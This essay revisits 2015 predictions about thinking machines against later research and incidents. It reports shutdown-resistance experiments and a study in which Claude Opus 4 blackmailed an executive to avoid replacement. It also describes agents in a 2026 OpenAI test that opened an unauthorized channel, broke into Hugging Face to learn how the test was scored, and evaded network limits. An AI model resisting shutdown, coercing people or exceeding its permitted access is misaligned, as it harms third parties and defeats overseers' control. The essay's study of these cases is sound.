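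Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the results showed confusion rather than a wish to survive. The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Palisade's researchers tested more models and wordings. They agreed that clear instructions mattered, and found that wording that evoked survival also affected the results. But in the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of runs despite instructions not to.

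The critics' explanation is a good reply to headlines about machines that fear death, but it doesn't help Pinker much. If o3 interfered because it was trying to finish its problems, it did so for the reason Pinker left out, the same one that leads the robot to bolt the kitchen door so it can get dinner on the table. The remedy does support him somewhat, since a better-worded instruction is the sort of ordinary fix he expected.

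In a second experiment, in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested how 16 models responded to the prospect of being replaced. Each model managed email at a fictional company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The situation was contrived and left the model few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In another version, the model made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research of this kind to the 1970s experiments on teaching apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They have a point,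 because we can't infer from one artificial scenario how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents, which are AI models that can take actions on a computer by themselves. On 26 August METR published a short independent investigation of the agents' behavior and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

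An investigator has to infer an aim like that from what the agents wrote, which may not reveal what caused their behavior. But if METR is right, Pinker's question can be answered without alpha-male psychology, because the agents' task was to do well on a test and they got past the barriers around them to do that.

Pinker's prediction that people would keep adjusting AI in response to feedback did better. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around a restriction on its network access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

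They were using it late, however. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The September failure came after the first round of repairs. A company that finds a fault must also be willing to delay its work. When Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems, and said that the hardest safety work still lay ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company was unprofitable and had some $900 billion in commitments for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, so delay would be expensive.

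The experiments and the incident contradict Pinker's view that a machine would have no reason to get around its safeguards. It is still unclear whether ordinary engineering will be enough. So far the accidents have been small enough to learn from, but Pinker expected engineers to design effective precautions in advance, and they did not.

### Was deep learning too shallow?

One of the limits Brooks described was that programs could recognize a baby in a photograph but could not locate it in the image. Programs have since overcome that limit. Meta's *Segment Anything*, released in 2023, outlines almost any object a user points to. The other half of his example has held up better, since parents still cannot buy a robot that can feed a baby or change its diaper.

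Brooks also wrote that a chess program could teach a person only by playing against them. Researchers at Google DeepMind later extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters positions illustrating them. The grandmasters then became better at finding the moves. Brooks was partly right, since people still had to extract the ideas, but they could learn more from the program than he had allowed.

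Brooks's general warning about mistaking performance for competence still applies. The models that METR tested in November can complete programming tasks that take people many hours, but they could not design one useful test for METR's staff. A person who could complete those tasks could probably design at least one. Brooks drew two further conclusions, and neither has held up as well. One was that people were "grossly overestimating" what machines could do then and over the next few decades. But some informed people recently underestimated AI's contribution to AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up the work substantially, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a gain of only 15% to 30% in 2026. The actual estimate was about 100%.

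Brooks also concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". Events have contradicted this conclusion, though they have supported the warning he based it on. The Hugging Face incident was far from a machine takeover, but it showed that a system without human competence can still escape the environment its makers put it in, and that a program can break into a company without understanding what a company is.

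Kosko predicted that tomorrow's thinking machines would be old algorithms on faster computers. Much of this came true. Developers still train networks with backpropagation, and technology companies' spending on computing suggests that they agree with him about the importance of computing power. But there were also new ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the company's recent acceleration.

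Kosko's forecast about methods was largely borne out, but he underestimated what the old algorithms would be able to do. He expected them to get better at recognizing patterns, and took comfort from the fact that they only climb hills of probability. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1961 that simple hill climbing on one level may look like sudden insight on another. Kosko meant this as a warning against being impressed. But it can also mean that hill climbing is enough to produce what we call insight, in which case knowing how a program works tells us little about how much it can do.

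Lloyd thought that deep learning could tell us only "what our own neural networks knew all along", such as which scrawled digit is a 7. AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, has since contradicted this by predicting the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which people did not already know. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lloyd's complaint that the method is conceptually shallow is harder to judge, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without giving a theory of why it folds that way.

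### Has any system taken Dietterich's fourth step?

In 2015 Dietterich knew of no system that had taken his fourth step, giving the machines it designs the autonomy and resources to design better ones.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised the work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said that month that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

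Companies have an interest in such claims, and their evidence has not always been good. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February analysis of the risk from automated research and judged that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and question framing.

METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate it also called very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)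 also reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, since a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also says that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

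A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose a laboratory needed a year for each major improvement when people did all the work, and needs six months with AI. If each improved model halves the time to the next, the steps take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Any number of steps would then fit within a year, which is an intelligence explosion. If later improvements are harder to find and this cancels out the extra help, every step takes six months, and progress stays at twice its old speed. The pace measured during the first six months would be the same in both cases.

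The evidence on this question is mixed. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, so it still needs people in every round. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had no confidence in that finding.

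Based on what is publicly known, Dietterich's statement is still true. People decide which models to train and how much computing each one gets. But his four steps made the danger seem to arrive only with the last one. At Anthropic, the pace doubled while people still controlled the fourth step. A laboratory moving that fast has less time to understand each new design before building it, and Dietterich made that understanding a condition for safety.

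His remedy has held up less well than his observation. He thought engineers could easily limit a new system's resources. OpenAI's engineers had limits in place in July, and although the agents did not design any successors, they acquired a means of communication and access to another company's computers that nobody had given them. One failure doesn't prove that limits can't work, and OpenAI has strengthened its own since, but the failure does contradict his claim that setting them is easy.

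### Claims that no event could test

Some dismissals cannot be tested this way. Gelernter argued that happiness lies outside computation, and he could accept any behavior from a machine and still deny that it was happy. Fitch could likewise maintain that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it, whatever the computer did. Schank wrote, in a passage that MIRI excerpts, that there is "nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". Events can show that people are frightened, but whether they should be is a judgment about whether their fear is reasonable.

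Other claims have no deadline. Helbing believed that thinking machines would eventually follow ethical principles, so an unethical machine in any given year can't refute him. The prediction that machines would never take over has the opposite problem, because no number of years without a takeover can confirm it. Each such year is only weak evidence while machines lack the ability to take over, and a takeover would refute the prediction too late for the result to be useful.

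Pinker proposed a test for consciousness, which most contributors treated as untestable. If an intelligent robot asked, without prompting, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that any sufficiently complicated system of this type has them. Today's language models learn from human writing that includes centuries of people asking that very question, so a model that asked it might only be repeating them. In 2015 it was reasonable to assume that the question would have to come from the robot itself. To run Pinker's test properly now, someone would have to train a capable model on text that contained no discussion of consciousness.

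## Which contributors later changed their minds?

Someone who wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was distant and harmless could since have changed their mind about when it will arrive, whether it is dangerous, or what to do about it. Any of these views can change without the others. For example, a person could come to expect superintelligence within ten years and still think it safe, or still expect it in a century but decide that governments should start regulating now.

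Signatures are the easiest evidence to check. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2024, the Center's list of signatories included 19 of the 192 people who wrote for the collection. These 19 account for 17 essays, because the three founders of DeepMind wrote one together.

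| Position in 2015 | Signed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Worried | Aguirre, Harris, Omohundro, Rees, Russell, Schneier, Tallinn, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| Skeptical | Dennett, Norvig |
| Neither, or not classified | Chris Anderson, Christian, Clark, Hassabis, Legg, Levi, Suleyman, Topol |

Of the 50 essays coded for the two theses about goals, six of the nine worried ones were by people who signed the statement, as were two of the 15 skeptical ones and two of the other 26. So most of these signatories were already worried or had not taken a side.

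Chris Anderson of TED may be the contributor who most clearly changed his mind, since in 2015 he did not expect intelligent machines to destroy us. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, also seems to have changed her mind. Rafaeli's column, which Edge reprinted, lists Levi among those who saw thinking machines as inevitable and largely an everyday matter, to be managed responsibly like any other.

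Pinker, Brooks, Marcus, Gopnik and Bostrom are not on the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, so the listed names are probably genuine. But a missing name is weak evidence of a person's views, since few people would conclude from Bostrom's absence that he thought the risk negligible.

We can't infer much from a signature either, because the sentence gives no probability, date or cause. Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog a few days after signing that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He took the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking about.

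### Dennett and Norvig

In 2015 Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend. On 9 March 2019 he debated the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn, and Brockman (2019) published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett agreed that conscious AI is possible, since we are "robots made of robots made of robots", but added, "we're not going to see it." He compared building it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which would be possible in principle but would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He said we already have plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would not be as good.

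This argument is better than the one about urban legends because it gives a reason for doubt. It is close to what Pinker wrote about motivation, and the sums companies now spend on AI count against both.

Dennett wanted "smart tools, intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues". He used "colleague" to mean someone who can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision, and he thought AI was nowhere near that. Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted it was realistic, because people have strong incentives to let a tool act on its own advice. Google Maps shows a route and leaves the driving to you, but Tesla then added a button that lets the car follow the route itself on freeways. Chalmers expected the same shift in financial markets and in war, where a system that only advises a soldier would eventually be too slow.

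Dennett conceded that the issue was real and important. He replied that we don't want to give AI complete autonomy, partly because people can back up and restore a program, which makes it invulnerable in a way we aren't. That is a reason not to build autonomous machines, but Chalmers had asked how anyone would prevent people from building them. The two were closer on timing. Chalmers did not expect superintelligence within fifty years, though he thought people had to worry about it already.

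Dennett also complained that the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person, had taught engineers to value deception. He called the humanlike manner of assistants such as Siri "false advertising". He expected elderly care to be the main market for AI, and disliked the idea of millions of old people settling for a fake companion.

In May 2023 he turned this complaint into a proposal in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay for *The Atlantic*. He argued that passing off software as a person should be a crime, like passing counterfeit money, and that companies should be liable for it. He suggested marking AI output so that other devices would detect it, much as some photocopiers recognize a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy them. He signed the statement on extinction the same month.

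Dennett's view of what to do had therefore changed. In 2015 he mostly recommended personal discipline, but by 2023 he wanted criminal laws. It is harder to say whether his view of the danger had changed. He could have signed the warning about extinction while still believing that mindless machines were the threat, since he thought that depending on them could end in social collapse. But he had also called alarm about superintelligence a distraction, which would have been a good reason not to sign if he still believed it. He died in April 2024.

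Peter Norvig wrote in the excerpt that MIRI chose that the world is complex and that adding AI "doesn't fundamentally change things." CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists him, Dietterich and Shanahan as signatories of that January's open letter. Someone who thought AI no more dangerous than aviation could have signed that call for research. The 2023 statement, which Norvig also signed, makes a much stronger claim because it lists AI alongside nuclear war. Dietterich and Shanahan are not among its listed signatories.

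Norvig also came to think more highly of the machines. In October 2023 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading chatbots were already an early, flawed form of artificial general intelligence. That view is consistent with his 2015 doubt that a very fast mind could make peace in the Middle East.

### The founders of DeepMind

In their 2015 essay, "A Short Distance Ahead—and Plenty to Be Done", Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman quoted Norvig's joke that people used to complain that AI was a failure and now complained that it was a success. They wrote that "the reality is not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. They noted that many difficult technical problems remained, and hoped that AI would help people make sense of data and invent new technologies.

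The essay was probably milder than what Legg, at least, believed. He had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for this century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google had bought DeepMind a year before the essay appeared, and the head of a new subsidiary has reasons to sound calm. When Legg signed the 2023 statement, he was returning to a concern he had voiced before.

By 2023 Suleyman had left to run Inflection AI, and he later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. In an essay of August 2025 he argued that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person, which is close to what Dennett wanted. That November he announced that Microsoft would pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within set limits and serve people. In 2015 he had written about helping people extract meaning from data, so he now thought far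 more was achievable. He evidently thought that signing a warning about extinction was compatible with building the technology.

Hassabis has been the most explicit about policy. In an interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he predicted that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. He worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation that could keep up with them.

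In July, Hassabis called for the United States to set up a standards body and for developers to share each new model with it 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Under his proposal, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, but only if major risks came to light. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace frontier development.

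Thirty days may not be long enough to find one. METR's investigators were still unsure of some of their findings after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A check before launch would also miss dangers that arise earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all published detailed and remarkably similar proposals for regulation within five weeks that summer. In the same weeks, the American government twice restricted or delayed access to advanced models. Companies that expect rules would like to help draft them, so the three men had a commercial reason to write. A slowdown that binds every laboratory also hurts each of them less than stopping alone. These motives don't show that Hassabis is insincere, but his proposals would be better evidence of a changed mind if he had given something up by making them.

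### Skeptics who held their ground

Pinker's argument has hardly changed, as his debate with Scott Aaronson showed. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he compared the fear of superintelligence to a worry that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off our cattle. His comparison has the same fault as Slingerland's with screwdrivers, since neither a jet nor a screwdriver chooses between plans.

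Brooks has kept his opinion too. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He expected a robot that seems as attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, and did not expect to live to see one that understands people as a six-year-old does. These predictions fit the long timescales he gave in 2014.

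None of the other skeptics has made dated predictions that could prove him wrong, as Brooks has. But his predictions are mostly about how closely machines will resemble animals and people, and the danger may not depend on that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were nothing like a faithful dog. Brooks could be right about every date on his list and still be wrong that fears of runaway AI have no basis.

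Gary Marcus separates the timing of thinking machines from their danger more clearly than anyone else in the collection. His 2015 essay argued that machines would not be thinking anytime soon, but he was never as relaxed about the risk as Brooks. In *The New Yorker* in 2013, he had warned that once machines could improve themselves, nobody could simply dismiss the risk that they might outwit people in a contest for resources.

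In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he testified to a Senate committee alongside Altman and called for new agencies to oversee AI. He still thought the technology was badly overrated, and when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". His low opinion of it is consistent with wanting strict regulation, because a program that people trust and that often fails can do a great deal of harm. Dennett had a similar fear in 2015.

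Alison Gopnik wrote a newspaper column about the 2015 question, and Edge reprinted part of it. She said that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, and she preferred to ask whether machines can learn as well as three-year-olds. In March 2025 she and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that large AI models are "cultural and social technologies" rather than intelligent agents in the making. They compared the models to writing, print and markets, which also give people access to what other people know.

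This resembles Lanier's account of translation software, and it raises his questions, such as who gets paid and who controls the system. It works quite well as a description of a chatbot that summarizes documents, but less well for a program that works alone for hours, finds a way around an obstacle and leaves messages for other programs, because a library does none of those things. Gopnik could answer that such programs are still recombining what people have written, which may be true but doesn't limit what they can do with it.

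Some of the skeptics died before much of the evidence appeared. Freeman Dyson died in February 2020. Roger Schank died in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Have the worried moved?

The contributors who were worried in 2015 mostly asked for research, but several now ask for a ban. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and Aguirre helped to found, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

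*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names three signatories who wrote for the 2015 collection: Russell and the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather. Tegmark and Aguirre, who run the institute, speak for the campaign in the same press release, so at least five contributors are publicly attached to it. The petition later passed 71,000 signatures, and other contributors may well have signed. Of the three named signatories, only Russell also appears on the 2023 list. Signing was not a change of mind for Wilczek, who had helped write Hawking's 2014 warning.

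Russell changed his mind about what to do. In 2015 he relied partly on companies' own incentive to teach machines human values, but ten years later he was asking governments to step in. He describes the proposed prohibition on superintelligence as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus, which resembles the rule that a company must show a drug is safe before selling it. The condition about public support goes further, because the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it.

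Aguirre seems to have changed his mind about timing. In 2015 he thought general-purpose AI was very unlikely within ten years. The press release from the institute he now directs cites leading experts who believe that superintelligence, a much more demanding standard, is less than ten years away.

In his 2015 essay, Tegmark urged readers to prepare, and in 2025 he was campaigning for prohibition. He claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates his own institute's poll. The poll found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated pace of development, so the other 95% would include anyone who was undecided or wanted only light rules. The more relevant figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

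Omohundro still favors the same remedy, software that people can prove to be safe. In a 2023 paper, he and Tegmark argued that such proofs are the only path to controllable general AI. Harris proposed no remedy in his 2015 essay, and the 2023 statement he signed doesn't include one either. In his next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do with their lives if advanced AI went well. This is more a change of topic than of opinion, since he had always thought a very good outcome possible.

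Yudkowsky has moved furthest. In 2015 he treated the problem as one for researchers. In March 2023 he refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* magazine that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters that train such systems, under an international agreement, and to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country broke it. Two months later he signed the sentence about extinction that Schneier also signed, though Schneier did not expect AI to cause extinction.
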